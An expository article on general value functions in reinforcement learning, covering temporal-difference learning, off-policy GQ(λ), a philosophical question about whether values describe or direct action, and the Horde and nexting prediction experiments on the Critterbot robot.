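# General value functions: predicting signals other than reward, and what makes a value direct action

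## Background: value functions, and the difference between describing and directing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards that are higher when things go well, without being shown the right action. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. A general value function applies the same mathematics to any signal, such as a light reading, in place of reward. This extension makes an existing philosophical question practical. When a system holds a number about its own future, does the number describe what will happen, direct what the system does, or both? Stating the question precisely requires starting with the ordinary case, where the number is about reward.

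### States, rewards and returns

An agent is the program or robot that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. Time runs in discrete steps, each lasting perhaps a fraction of a second on a robot. At every step the agent senses the state of the environment, often incompletely, and takes an action. One step later the environment produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number, and the cycle repeats. The designer chooses the rewards to fit the task. In a race, every step might give a reward of −1, so a faster finish gives a higher total. In a board game, a win might give +1 and a loss −1.

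A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always turn left" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every junction.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. If the interaction never ends this sum can grow without limit, so designers usually shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

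Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), a paper about a robot that learned many predictions in parallel, gives a second interpretation of γ, in which the process has a constant probability, 1 − γ, of stopping at each step. With γ = 0.9, the process runs for ten steps on average.

The return is uncertain in advance, because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. Values are averages over that uncertainty, and there are two of them:

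- The state value, Vπ(s), is the expected return from state s when policy π chooses every action.
- The action value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a now and π chooses every action after that. The letter has stuck, and researchers often say "Q-value".

The state value is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often π takes each action. Both kinds of value depend on π, so a chess position has one value for a grandmaster and another for a beginner.

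### A forecast that is also a ranking

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent moves through a column of five cells. It can move up or down from the three middle cells, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

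Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step and there is no discount (γ = 1). The return is 1 if the agent finishes at the bottom and 0 if it finishes at the top, so each value is the probability of finishing at the bottom.

| Cell | Value of moving up | Value of moving down | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lower | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |

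The 0.75 in the middle row is a forecast that an agent that moves down from the middle cell and tosses coins from then on will finish at the bottom three times in four. Anyone can check this by running the experiment a few thousand times and counting. The same number can also be used to rank the two moves. Since 0.75 is more than 0.25, moving down is the better choice, and no further calculation is needed.

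A good forecast need not give a useful ranking, however. If the best possible policy replaces the coin-tosser, still without a discount, both actions in the middle cell have the value 1. As Murphy points out, this is because an agent that plays perfectly afterwards reaches the goal whichever way it first goes. The forecasts are exactly right but give no guidance. A discount factor of 0.9 restores the ranking, with 0.9 for moving down and about 0.73 for moving up, since the detour delays the reward by two steps. Conversely, bad forecasts can give a useful ranking. Adding 10 to every number in the table makes the forecasts absurd, since they were probabilities, but leaves the ranking in each row unchanged.

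### Learning values from experience

With five cells, one can solve for the values on paper. An agent that does not know how its environment works has to estimate them from experience. The obvious way is to follow the policy to the end of an episode, record the return, and average over many episodes. This works, but the agent learns nothing until each episode ends, and individual returns vary widely because each depends on many chance events.

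Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead. Say the agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r on the way. The rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The target, r + γV(s′), combines one step of real experience with the agent's current estimate of everything after that step. The bracketed term, called the temporal-difference error, measures how far the old estimate was from the target. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes.

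Suppose all the estimates in the column of cells start at 0 and η is 0.5. The agent moves from the lower cell into the bottom end and receives 1, so the estimate for the lower cell rises to 0.5. In a later episode, it moves from the middle cell to the lower cell. It receives no reward, but the estimate for the middle cell rises from 0 to 0.25 because the estimate for the lower cell is now 0.5. Information about the goal thus spreads back up the column one cell at a time. The agent can learn action values with the same rule by using state-action pairs in place of states.

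Because the rule corrects one guess with another, its estimates may not converge to the true values. According to Murphy, they do converge under suitable conditions if the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, but they may diverge when a nonlinear approximator, such as a neural network, has to generalise across states. Murphy also notes that with γ = 0 the rule reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule from the study of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another.

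The rule as written takes the policy as fixed. If the policy chooses actions by tossing a coin, the rule estimates the value of always choosing them that way.

### Why choosing the highest value improves a policy

Now suppose the agent uses the table to choose its actions. In each cell it takes the action with the highest value, which is called a "greedy" policy. It moves down in every cell and always reaches the goal, whereas the agent that tossed a coin reached it from the upper cell one time in four.

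This holds in general. Suppose an agent follows some policy π except at its first step, where it takes the highest-valued action. Its expected return is then the largest action value in that state, which is at least as high as the state value because the state value is an average of the action values. By the same reasoning, taking the highest-valued action at the second step as well cannot lower the expected return. Repeating this at every step produces a greedy policy whose expected return is at least as high as π's from any starting state. This result is the policy improvement theorem. Sutton and colleagues add that the old and new policies perform equally well only if both are already optimal.

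So an agent can estimate the values of its policy, act greedily with respect to them, estimate the values of the new policy, and repeat. With finitely many states and actions, this process must stop at an optimal policy, because each earlier round improves the policy and the number of deterministic policies is finite. The column has eight such policies, since there are two choices in each of its three cells.

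The theorem assumes the true values of π. An agent working from estimates may pick an action whose value it has overestimated, and if it always picks the highest estimate, it may never discover that another action was better. Practical agents therefore explore some of the time. Murphy compares two ways of doing this on a pair of actions with estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. One rule picks at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate, so it takes the 5.1 action 95% of the time. The other, the Boltzmann rule, makes the probability of an action rise smoothly with its estimate, and it takes the 5.1 action only 55% of the time. When the estimates are 2 and 8, the Boltzmann rule picks the better action almost always, while the first rule still picks it 95% of the time. An agent's action-selection rule is the part that turns internal quantities into actions,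 and the same estimates can lead to quite different behaviour under different rules.

Improving the policy can also make the old forecasts wrong for the new policy. In the table, moving down from the middle cell has a value of 0.75. An agent that acts greedily on the table moves down and then keeps moving down, so its return is 1. The 0.75 is still correct for the coin-tosser, but the greedy agent has to learn new values to forecast its own return accurately.

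### Inventories, shopping lists and the call of a hen

The philosopher Millikan (1995) begins *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* with a grocery list, an example she credits to G. E. M. Anscombe. The same list could be used as an inventory of what is in the bag or as a shopping list. Suppose it includes eggs and the bag has none. If the list is an inventory, the list is wrong, and the remedy is to cross out the eggs. If it is a shopping list, the contents of the bag are wrong, and the remedy is to buy some eggs.

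A representation is descriptive, as a belief is, if a mismatch with the world counts as an error in the representation. A directive representation specifies what a system should bring about, and it is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. Desires, commands and blueprints are directive. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state directive; Millikan appeals to its function, in roughly the sense that an organ has a function.

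She proposes that some representations both describe and direct. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle creature with a head at each end. One of her examples is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she has found food. The call's function is to bring the chicks over to eat, so it is directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat!". It can serve this function only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it is also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now".

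Millikan thinks the call, which describes and directs at once, is a more primitive kind of signal than a pure description or a pure directive, rather than a combination of the two. A chick that received a pure description would need to combine it with a desire to eat and then infer that it should walk over. On her account, chicks make no such inference, and the call leads directly to walking. She offers this as a reasonable assumption, without experimental evidence. An animal can use pure descriptions only if it can combine them with goals, and pure directives only if it can combine them with facts, so both demand more of the animal than the call does.

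The hen's call has different descriptive and directive contents, but in other cases the two are the same. Millikan suggests that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention to leave at noon directs a person to leave then, and it also describes part of the future, so the person can plan the rest of the day around it.

### The question about action values

The distinction between describing and directing seems to apply to action values too. During temporal-difference learning, when an estimate doesn't match what happens, the update rule corrects the estimate, as one corrects an inventory. When the agent then becomes greedy, it keeps the estimates as they are and changes its behaviour, which is more like going back to the shop for an item on the shopping list that one forgot to buy.

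The comparison with the shopping list is imperfect. A shopper tries to make the bag match the list, but the greedy agent doesn't try to bring about a return of 0.75, and in the column it gets 1. If the 0.75 directs anything, it directs the agent to move down, and only in combination with the 0.25 for moving up. The hen's call is a closer comparison, because "here's food" and "come and eat" are also different contents. Sutton and colleagues accept both roles. They treat a value function as the exact answer to a question about future reward, note that people often estimate one solely to improve a policy, and conclude that the theory gives a meaning to knowledge about goals as well as to predictions.

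An action value might direct behavior because of the kind of number it is, or because of what the agent does with it. The expected return from an action measures how good the action is by the standard of the reward, so one could hold that a system full of such numbers already has something like preferences, whatever else is true of it. On the second view, 0.75 and 0.25 are a pair of forecasts until an action-selection rule compares them and moves the agent down. The two possibilities are hard to separate in ordinary reinforcement learning, because agents that learn the value of reward nearly always use it to choose their actions. They are easier to separate when an agent can learn a number of the same form to predict its light sensor's readings.

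## General value functions: how any signal can take the place of reward

The temporal-difference rule uses the reward only by adding it to the next estimate, so the same arithmetic works with any other signal in its place. The designer of a general value function (GVF) can freely choose this signal, the policy and the stopping rule.

### The definition

Researchers usually label an action value with its policy alone, as in Qπ. Sutton and colleagues point out that it depends equally on the functions that supply the rewards, and they write everything out as inputs:

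q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[ G | S₀ = s, A₀ = a, later actions ∼ π, n ∼ γ ]

G = r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(Sₙ) + z(Sₙ)

As with any action value, π chooses every action after a. The sum G stops at step n, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do on the way. The four functions after the semicolon are the question functions, which fix what the GVF predicts:

- The target policy π is the policy that the prediction is about. The agent may be following it, or may never have followed it.
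- The termination function γ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each state. On arrival in a state s, the sum continues with probability γ(s) and stops with probability 1 − γ(s).
- The function r gives the number to add on arrival in each state. Sutton and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward, and later work calls it the cumulant.
- The function z gives one last number to add in the state where the sum stops. This is the terminal cumulant.

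An ordinary value function is the special case in which r, z and γ all come from the agent's task.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of a board game. In the ordinary value function, r is 0 on every move and z is the result, +1 or −1. Setting r to 1 and z to 0, and leaving the rest unchanged, makes the value function predict how many more moves the game will last, which a player might also want to know. In the same position, a program might compute an ordinary value of 0.6 (which, without draws, means winning four games in five) and a second value of 12, the predicted number of moves remaining.

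When an ordinary episode ends, something changes in the world, as when a game finishes and the players set up the pieces again. A GVF's termination function ends only the sum being predicted, which Sutton and colleagues call pseudo-termination. They illustrate it with a race. One prediction might stop at the halfway point, though the runner carries on. The runner's spouse might care only about when the runner gets home for dinner, well after the finish. Neither prediction affects the run, so an agent can learn any number of predictions with different stopping points from a single stream of experience.

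### Cumulant, discount and policy

Later papers mostly use three question functions instead of four. White and Sutton (2017), in *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide*, fold the terminal cumulant into the ordinary one by adding (1 − γ(s′))z(s′) on arrival in each state s′. In the board game, γ is 1 until the game ends, so this term is 0 on every move except the last, when γ is 0 and the term equals the result.

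Writing c for the cumulant at each step, the return becomes:

G = c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …

*Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn many predictions, uses this form. It gives the same expected value as the version with random stopping. In that version, the third cumulant counts only if the sum continues past two arrivals, which has probability γ₁γ₂. With a constant γ, the products are powers of the discount factor.

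A constant γ sets a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. White gives the example of predicting a robot's bump sensor readings over the next two seconds if it drives forward. At ten steps per second, this corresponds to a γ of 0.95. A γ of 0.9875 extends the horizon to eight seconds, long enough to predict whether the robot will be charging if it heads for its dock. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) makes the time scale an input to the estimator, so one set of weights can give predictions for many values of γ.

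A γ that varies can express conditions that a constant cannot. In White's car examples, the sum might stop at the halfway mark, when rain begins, or when the fuel runs low. The cumulant might be the fuel the car burns, the temperature outside, or a signal that is 1 whenever the car is too close to the one in front. The car could learn to predict the outside temperature even though it isn't something a driver would try to maximise.

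### A robot approaching a wall

The learning rule also works on signals other than reward. For example, a robot stands three steps from a wall. The target policy is always to drive forward, the cumulant is 1 on every step, and the sum stops at the wall. The value is then the number of steps left to the wall, so the true values are 3, 2 and 1 when the robot is three, two and one steps away.

The robot starts with every estimate at 0 and uses a step size of 0.5. It drives to the wall, someone carries it back, and it drives to the wall again.

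| | Three steps away | Two steps away | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After two passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| After ten passes | 2.93 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

On the first pass, every target is 1 + 0, so every estimate moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second pass, the target for the three-step position is 1 + 0.5, because the next position's estimate is now 0.5. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.0. The estimate for the two-step position also rises to 1.0. The last position has only the wall after it, which adds nothing, so its target is still 1 and its estimate rises only to 0.75.

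If a designer had given the robot a reward of 1 for every step before the wall, every line of the table would be the same. If the reward were −1, only the sign of each number would change.

The example also has action values. From the three-step position, driving forward has the value 3. Reversing one step and driving forward from then on has the value 5, for one step back and four forward. These values have the same form as those a greedy agent compares when it chooses a move, but they are predictions of how many steps the robot will take to reach the wall.

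### What makes an estimate accurate

Sutton and colleagues claim that value functions have a semantics, meaning a definite account of what makes a number true. The question functions define a question about the world, the true value function is its exact answer, and the agent's estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches that answer. They suggest measuring accuracy by the squared difference between the estimate and the true value, averaged over some distribution of states and actions. After two passes the robot's errors are 2, 1 and 0.25, so the average squared error over the three positions is about 1.69. If the average counted only the position next to the wall, it would be about 0.06, so anyone claiming accuracy has to say which situations the claim covers.

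The right answer depends on the world as well as the question. If the wheels start to slip, so that the robot moves forward on only half of its attempts, the true values double to 6, 4 and 2. The question hasn't changed, but an estimate of 3 that used to be right is now wrong. A question like "How long would it take to reach the wall from here?" also has a right answer even if the robot never follows the target policy of driving forward.

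The learning rule does not use this definition directly. At the start of the second pass, the estimate for the three-step position is 0.5 and its true error is 2.5, but the temporal-difference error is 1 because the rule uses the next estimate and has no access to the true value. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that the true error can rarely be measured exactly. Measuring it by experiment would mean following the target policy many times from every state. They argue that the standard still exists and depends only on the signals the robot receives and the actions it takes. White keeps to the same restriction by having his robots predict their future sensor readings and never their position in the room, so anyone with the recorded data can check the predictions.

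### Questions and answers

Besides the question functions, the designer has to choose what Sutton and colleagues call the answer functions, which determine how the agent approximates the answer. They include the features, which are the numbers that describe each situation to the learner; the behaviour policy, which generates the experience; and λ, which sets how far an update relies on later outcomes rather than on the next estimate. At λ = 0 the update is the simple temporal-difference rule, and at λ = 1 it has the effect of waiting for the complete return. White and Sutton add an interest function, which specifies where accuracy matters most.

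These choices cannot change the correct value, but they can change the estimate the agent learns, which may not be the most accurate one its features allow. Suppose the robot's distance sensor gives the same reading at three steps and at two, so the agent must use one estimate, x, for both positions. The best estimate is 2.5, halfway between the true values, and learning with λ = 1 settles there. With λ = 0, the move from three steps to two has a target of 1 + x, which is always 1 above the current estimate and so pushes x up by the same amount each time. The move from two steps to one has a target of 2, which pulls x down once x is above 2. The two effects cancel when 1 + (2 − x) = 0, so x settles at 3. That is right for the far position but wrong by 1 for the nearer one, giving an average squared error of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

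### Learning about one policy while following another

An agent with many GVFs usually has many target policies, but it can act in only one way at a time. Off-policy learning lets it learn many predictions at once, by using experience from a different behaviour policy wherever that policy agrees with a target policy. White gives the example of a driver who passes the shop on the way home, and so for part of the trip is also learning how long it takes to get to the shop.

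Such agreements are usually short. Suppose the robot picks at random between driving forward, reversing and resting. From three steps away, it drives straight to the wall only once in 27 attempts on average. But one action in three is a step forward, and each of those provides data about the policy of always driving forward. A method that can learn from single steps can therefore use far more of the robot's experience than one that needs the whole drive to the wall.

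To use these fragments, the learner weights them by the ratio

ρ = π(s, a) / b(s, a),

where b is the behaviour policy. For the random robot, ρ is 3 when it drives forward and 0 when it does anything else. Steps that the target policy would never take drop out, and the others count for more to make up for them. On average the ratio is 1.

This weighting is not enough to keep learning stable. White cites Baird's 1995 counterexample, in which ordinary off-policy temporal-difference learning drives the weights to infinity. The example uses a linear approximator, where each estimate is a weighted sum of the features, so the instability isn't confined to neural networks.

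A smaller example shows how this can happen. State A leads to state B, and B leads to the end. The cumulant is always 0, so both true values are 0. The agent has a single weight θ, and its features give estimates of θ in A and 2θ in B. With γ at 0.9, an update in A moves the estimate θ toward a target of 1.8θ, which pushes the weight away from 0. An update in B moves the estimate 2θ toward a target of 0, which pushes the weight back. If the agent always goes from A to B and then to the end, it visits both states equally often, and the push toward 0 is stronger. With a step size of 0.01, a weight that starts at 1 falls to about 0.001 in 200 episodes.

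If the behaviour policy instead stays in A nine times in ten, while the target policy still always moves on, the ratio is 0 for each step that stays in A and 10 for the move to B. The update in A therefore counts tenfold, while the update in B still counts once. After 200 episodes the weight has grown from 1 to about 1,400, although the right answer is 0 and the features can represent it exactly. The ratio corrects for the agent's choice of action in A, but not for how much time the agent spends there.

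Some stable methods already existed, such as least-squares methods, which solve for the weights directly. But White notes that their memory and computation grow with the square of the number of features. With 6,000 features, a robot would have to update tens of millions of numbers at each step, many times a second.

### What the GQ(λ) update does

Maei and Sutton (2010), in *GQ(lambda)*, presented an off-policy algorithm for action values whose cost per step grows only in proportion to the number of features. They extended earlier convergence proofs to it, for the case in which the target policy stays fixed. Sutton and colleagues used it for their robot a year later. Leaving out the interest function, each step computes four things:

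δ = c + γ′ θ·φ̄′ − θ·φ

e ← φ + γλρe

θ ← θ + η [ δe − γ′(1 − λ′)(w·e)φ̄′ ]

w ← w + η₂ [ δe − (w·φ)φ ]

Here φ holds the features of the current state and action, and θ holds the weights that produce the estimate. A dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A prime marks the next state, and η and η₂ are step sizes.

The first line is the temporal-difference error, except that it uses φ̄′, the next state's features averaged over the actions the target policy might take there. If the target policy always drives forward, the target includes the estimate for driving forward, even if the robot is about to reverse.

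The vector e in the second line is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent features. It lets an error at one step correct the estimates from several steps before. Maei and Sutton consider traces essential when a robot takes many short steps between a cause and its effect. The ratio ρ multiplies the old part of the record. When the robot does something the target policy would never do, ρ is 0, which erases the record of earlier steps because what happens next is no longer evidence about them. The current features need no ratio, since an action value takes the current action as given.

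In the third line, δe is the familiar correction, and the term after it deals with the instability. An ordinary temporal-difference update treats its target as fixed, but the target also depends on θ, and in the two-state example the target diverged. The extra term accounts for how a change in θ would move the target.

Computing that term exactly would require averages over all the agent's experience. The second set of weights, w, supplies a running approximation, and the fourth line trains these weights to predict the temporal-difference error from the features. In the two-state example, using the version of the method for state values, the ordinary update adds about 0.04 per episode when the weight is 1. Once w has settled, the extra term subtracts about 0.05, so the weight shrinks towards 0.

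White derives this family of updates from a quantity called the mean squared projected Bellman error. To compute it, one works out the targets that the current estimates imply, then finds the estimates closest to those targets that the features can express. The error is the squared distance between the current estimates and these closest ones, with more weight on states that the agent visits often. The method is stable because it follows the slope of this error downhill. But the error can be 0 when the predictions are wrong. For the robot that could not tell three steps from two, the error is 0 at an estimate of 3, where simple temporal-difference learning also settled, although 2.5 would have been more accurate.

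The proofs also require linear estimates and some technical conditions. Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues extended the approach to target policies that are greedy with respect to the learned values in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*. But Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues observe in *Prediction in Intelligence* that many ambitious projects with off-policy GVFs still use ordinary temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning, which lack these guarantees.

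### Earlier ways to predict more than reward

Temporal-difference learning had a use beyond predicting reward almost from the start. Sutton (1988) presented it as a general way to learn predictions and traced it back to Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one position by comparing that evaluation with its evaluation of the next.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, used the same method to learn the successor representation. For each state, this lists how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. In GVF terms, each entry has a cumulant of 1 in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. If the brightness of each state is known, multiplying it by the expected visits and adding the results gives a prediction of future light. All the entries share one policy and one constant discount, so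 a prediction can't have its own policy or stopping point. In the basic form, the agent also needs to know which state it is in.

*TD Models* (Sutton, 1995) combines predictions over different lengths of time in a single model of the world, intended for planning. It covers only fixed behaviour and gives no way to learn what would happen if the agent did something else.

Predictive state representations, which followed around 2002, deal with "what if" questions directly. They describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of passing certain tests, such as seeing a wall after turning left and stepping forward. The agent never needs to be told its true state. But each test is a fixed sequence of single actions and observations, so it can't express "drive until you reach a wall", which may take any number of steps. White adds that finding a minimal set of tests requires a combinatorial search.

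*Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2015), which dates from 2004, describes networks in which one prediction can be about another. The first node in a network might predict whether a light will be on at the next step. A second node predicts what the first node's prediction will be one step later, so it predicts the light two steps ahead. The paper separates a question network, which defines what each node predicts, from an answer network, which computes the predictions. The question and answer functions of a GVF follow the same division.

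Sutton and Tanner tested the method on a random walk through seven states, where the agent had to predict whether it would be at one of the ends a given number of steps later. After 50 steps of experience, the typical error of the 25-step predictions was 0.129. A method that compared each prediction with the eventual outcome had an error of 0.297 on the same data. The two methods were identical for predictions one step ahead. The networks also solved a version in which the agent could not see its state, but they failed to fully solve some other problems of that kind.

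Each link covered only one step and depended on at most a single action, so a prediction 25 steps ahead needed a chain of 25 nodes. With a GVF, the robot does the same amount of computation per step whether the wall is three steps away or three thousand, although it may need much more experience to learn the longer prediction. White contrasts this with one-step models, which a program must run repeatedly to look further ahead. Errors can build up either way. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) suggests that the errors that compound as a model runs forward and those that spread as value estimates are updated from one another may be two forms of the same problem. The networks do keep one advantage, since White concedes that the computation a GVF needs to predict a signal an exact number of steps ahead grows with that number. GVFs are better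 suited to questions that end at an event.

Sutton, Rafols and Koop (2006), in *Temporal Abstraction in Temporal-difference Networks*, added the missing kind of question by letting a link stand for a whole way of behaving, with its own rule for when to stop. They tested this in a simulated room with coloured walls, where the agent could see only the colour directly in front of it. After 200,000 steps, the network had learned to keep track of which wall the agent was facing, much like a compass, as the agent turned in the open middle of the room. Their algorithm predicted what the agent would observe at the end of a course of action. They left out sums along the way, such as the number of steps to the wall, though they thought these would be simple to add.

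Most of the parts of a GVF now existed, but there was still no way to learn about one policy from the behaviour of another that took little computation and didn't risk the weights diverging. White credits Maei and Sutton's paper on GQ(λ), which supplied such a learning rule, with introducing GVFs. Sutton and colleagues built on that work and kept the idea of predictions about predictions. In their example, one GVF learns how likely the robot is to bump into something within a few seconds if it moves at random, which measures whether it is near an obstacle. A second GVF uses that estimate as its terminal cumulant to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle if it follows the wall to its end.

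## Horde and its successors: what the predictions were and how accurate they proved

Sutton and colleagues built Horde to answer many GVF questions at once on a robot. Each learner, called a demon, answers one question and has its own question functions and weights. All the demons share the same features and learn from the same stream of experience.

At each time step, a program turns the robot's sensor readings into a long list of features, nearly all of them 0. It uses tile coding, which divides a sensor's range into bands and assigns one feature to each band. If the bands are ten units wide, a reading of 194 sets the feature for 190–199 to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The behaviour policy then chooses an action, the robot carries it out, and new readings arrive. Every demon computes its own cumulant and termination value from the new readings and makes one GQ(λ) update.

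Demons don't store past experience, so the time and memory each step takes don't grow as they run. Estimates also take little computation when features are only 0 or 1, because each estimate is the sum of the weights whose features are 1. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons on laptops this way, with billions of features, of which a few thousand were 1 at any moment.

The robot used in Horde, the Critterbot, has a comma-shaped body with a tail and three wheels that let it move in any direction. Its sensors measure light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the distance to nearby objects, as well as internal conditions such as battery voltage and motor temperature. It can drive into walls for hours without damage and run for twelve hours on one charge.

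The readings are hard to model by hand. Computers in the next room may affect the magnetometer, and the light sensors pick up daylight, ceiling lights, reflections and the shadows of people leaning over. Sutton and colleagues thought that writing such a model might be futile, so they had the demons learn the patterns from experience.

### Time to an obstacle and time to stop

The two prediction experiments of 2011 concerned how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove forward and how long it would take to stop. Both predictions could matter for safety.

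| | Time to an obstacle | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | Always drive forward | Always take the stop action |
| Cumulant | 1 on every step | 1 on every step |
| Terminal cumulant | 0 | 0 |
| The sum stops when | The front infrared reading passes a threshold | A wheel's speed falls below a threshold |
| Features | 26 bands of the infrared reading | 8 bands of the wheel's speed |
| What the robot did | Drove forward, reversed and rested in a cycle | Alternated between spinning at full speed and resting |

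In the obstacle experiment, the robot drove toward a wall repeatedly. Sutton and colleagues compared the demon's prediction with the number of steps (about 30 milliseconds each) that actually followed, in three ranges of the infrared reading: 190–199, 210–219 and 230–239. The predictions closely matched the outcomes in all three ranges. The "obstacle" was defined as a sensor reading above a threshold, so the robot could check the prediction without anyone measuring where the wall was.

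In the stopping experiment, the correct prediction changed partway through. The robot started on carpet. After 338 visits to the high-speed region where the researchers tracked the demon's prediction, they suspended the robot in the air, and after visit 534 they put it on a wood floor. The prediction adjusted each time because the demon's step size stayed fixed at 0.1, which gave recent stops more weight than old ones. At visit 534, a plain average over all visits would still have given the carpet 63% of the weight.

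The predictions had no influence on the robot in either experiment, since it followed a fixed cycle whatever the demon predicted. Sutton and colleagues suggested that a robot could vary its behaviour according to its predicted impact and stopping times, but they did not test this. (In two other experiments the robot did act on learned values, to maximise sensor readings and to drive toward a light.)

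Each of these two experiments ran only one demon, with features drawn from the sensor most relevant to its question. They showed that a robot could learn an accurate GVF in real time, but not whether thousands of demons could all be accurate using the same features.

### Two thousand predictions at once

Psychologists use the word "nexting" for the way people and other animals constantly predict what is about to happen, such as the next note of a melody. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) had the Critterbot make 2,160 such predictions. They covered all 53 sensor readings and 487 of the robot's features, each at four time scales of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds.

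The robot followed the walls of a pen about two metres square, with a lamp at one edge. A fixed policy controlled it, with a 5% chance of a random action at each step. Every prediction was about this policy, so the researchers could use ordinary temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces and avoid the difficulties of off-policy learning. With 6,065 features, the 2,160 predictions used about 13 million weights in total. A laptop made and updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond time step.

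The robot ran for 3 hours and 20 minutes. Afterwards, the researchers used the recorded readings to calculate the return that had followed each moment, and compared it with the prediction made at the time. They looked most closely at a light sensor, whose reading reached its maximum each time the robot passed the lamp. In an eight-second prediction, a reading eight seconds away still has about 37% of the weight of the next one, so a good prediction should start to rise well before the robot reaches the lamp. A plot in the University of Alberta's *Nexting on a Reinforcement-Learning Robot* shows that the learned prediction began to rise several seconds before the light reading did, and also began to fall before it.

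Some error would remain even after perfect learning, because the features leave out part of the situation. To find out how much, Modayil and colleagues calculated the fixed weights that best fitted the whole recording. By the end of the run, the robot's light predictions were almost as accurate as those made with these weights. More laps of the same pen would therefore have helped little, and a substantial improvement would have needed better features.

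The error jumped once, after about two hours, when the robot stopped beside the lamp to let its motors cool, but it later came back down. A prediction learned from regular laps can be accurate for hours and still fail when the robot does something unusual.

In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues compared the light prediction with a standard forecasting model that used the sensor's last 300 readings, or 30 seconds of history. The model had a higher error than temporal-difference learning, even though the robot's features contained no history. But the robot could also use its other sensors, while the model had only the light readings, so the difference in error may be due to the inputs as much as the learning methods.

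"Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot" compared accuracy across all 2,160 predictions by dividing each one's mean squared error by the variance of its returns. Always predicting the average return would score 1. If the returns typically differ from their average by 10 and the predictions are typically off by 5, the score is 25/100, or 0.25. Every prediction finished below 1, and much of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. This is a low standard for any single prediction, since 0.95 would meet it, but it is more impressive that predictions about motor temperatures, accelerometers and everything else all met it with the same features and step size.

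The predictions did not affect the robot's movements because the wall-following policy never used them. Predicting more light, for example, did not make the robot turn toward the lamp. Modayil and colleagues state that the robot is not trying to maximise the signal it predicts.

### Predicting which joint a person will move

The same paper describes a robotic arm that helps people who have lost a limb learn to control a prosthesis. Muscle signals provide only a few control channels, so the user moves one joint at a time and presses to step through the joints in a fixed order. In one session of about 21 minutes, the user spent 10.4 minutes switching between joints.

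Modayil and colleagues gave the system four predictions, one for each joint's movement over the next 2.5 seconds. Within 15 minutes of learning, the joint with the highest prediction was often the one the user moved next. If the system offered the joints in order of their predictions, the user would need fewer presses, and the researchers estimated that switching would take 8.49 minutes, compared with 9.98 for the best fixed order.

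That saving of about 15% is a projection from recorded data. The predictions did not reorder the joints during the session. If the order kept changing, a user might take longer to find the right joint, and the researchers say the user would need adequate feedback from the system to benefit.

### A thousand ways of behaving

Nexting predicts the results of what the robot is already doing. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, which dates from 2012, White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) returned to predicting what would happen if the robot did something else. They noted that each of the 2011 Horde experiments had needed its own features, settings and behaviour, which would be impractical for thousands of predictions.

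In the first experiment, the Critterbot learned 795 predictions from random movement, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three time scales and five target policies. Each policy repeated a single action, such as driving forward or turning clockwise. The robot's action at each step matched only one policy, so only that policy's 159 demons learned from the step. All the demons used GTD(λ), a close relative of GQ(λ) that learns state values.

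Testing the predictions required the robot to follow the target policies. Every five seconds on average, it interrupted its random movement, repeated one of the five actions for five seconds with learning switched off, and then returned to the middle of the pen. Tests took up about half of the 7.3-hour run. The test schedule and the random rule determined every action, so the predictions again did not influence behaviour.

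The average normalised error finished below 1, a weaker result than in the nexting experiment, where the error finished below 1 for every prediction. However, the average included questions whose returns never varied, and White and colleagues defined the error for these as 1. No demon's weights diverged. Some had diverged in earlier runs with less conservative step sizes, so step sizes still had to be chosen carefully despite the convergence proofs.

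Tests of this kind are too slow for a thousand policies. A two-second prediction takes more than 30 seconds to test accurately, because the weights on later readings decrease only gradually. Testing a thousand such predictions once each would take over eight hours.

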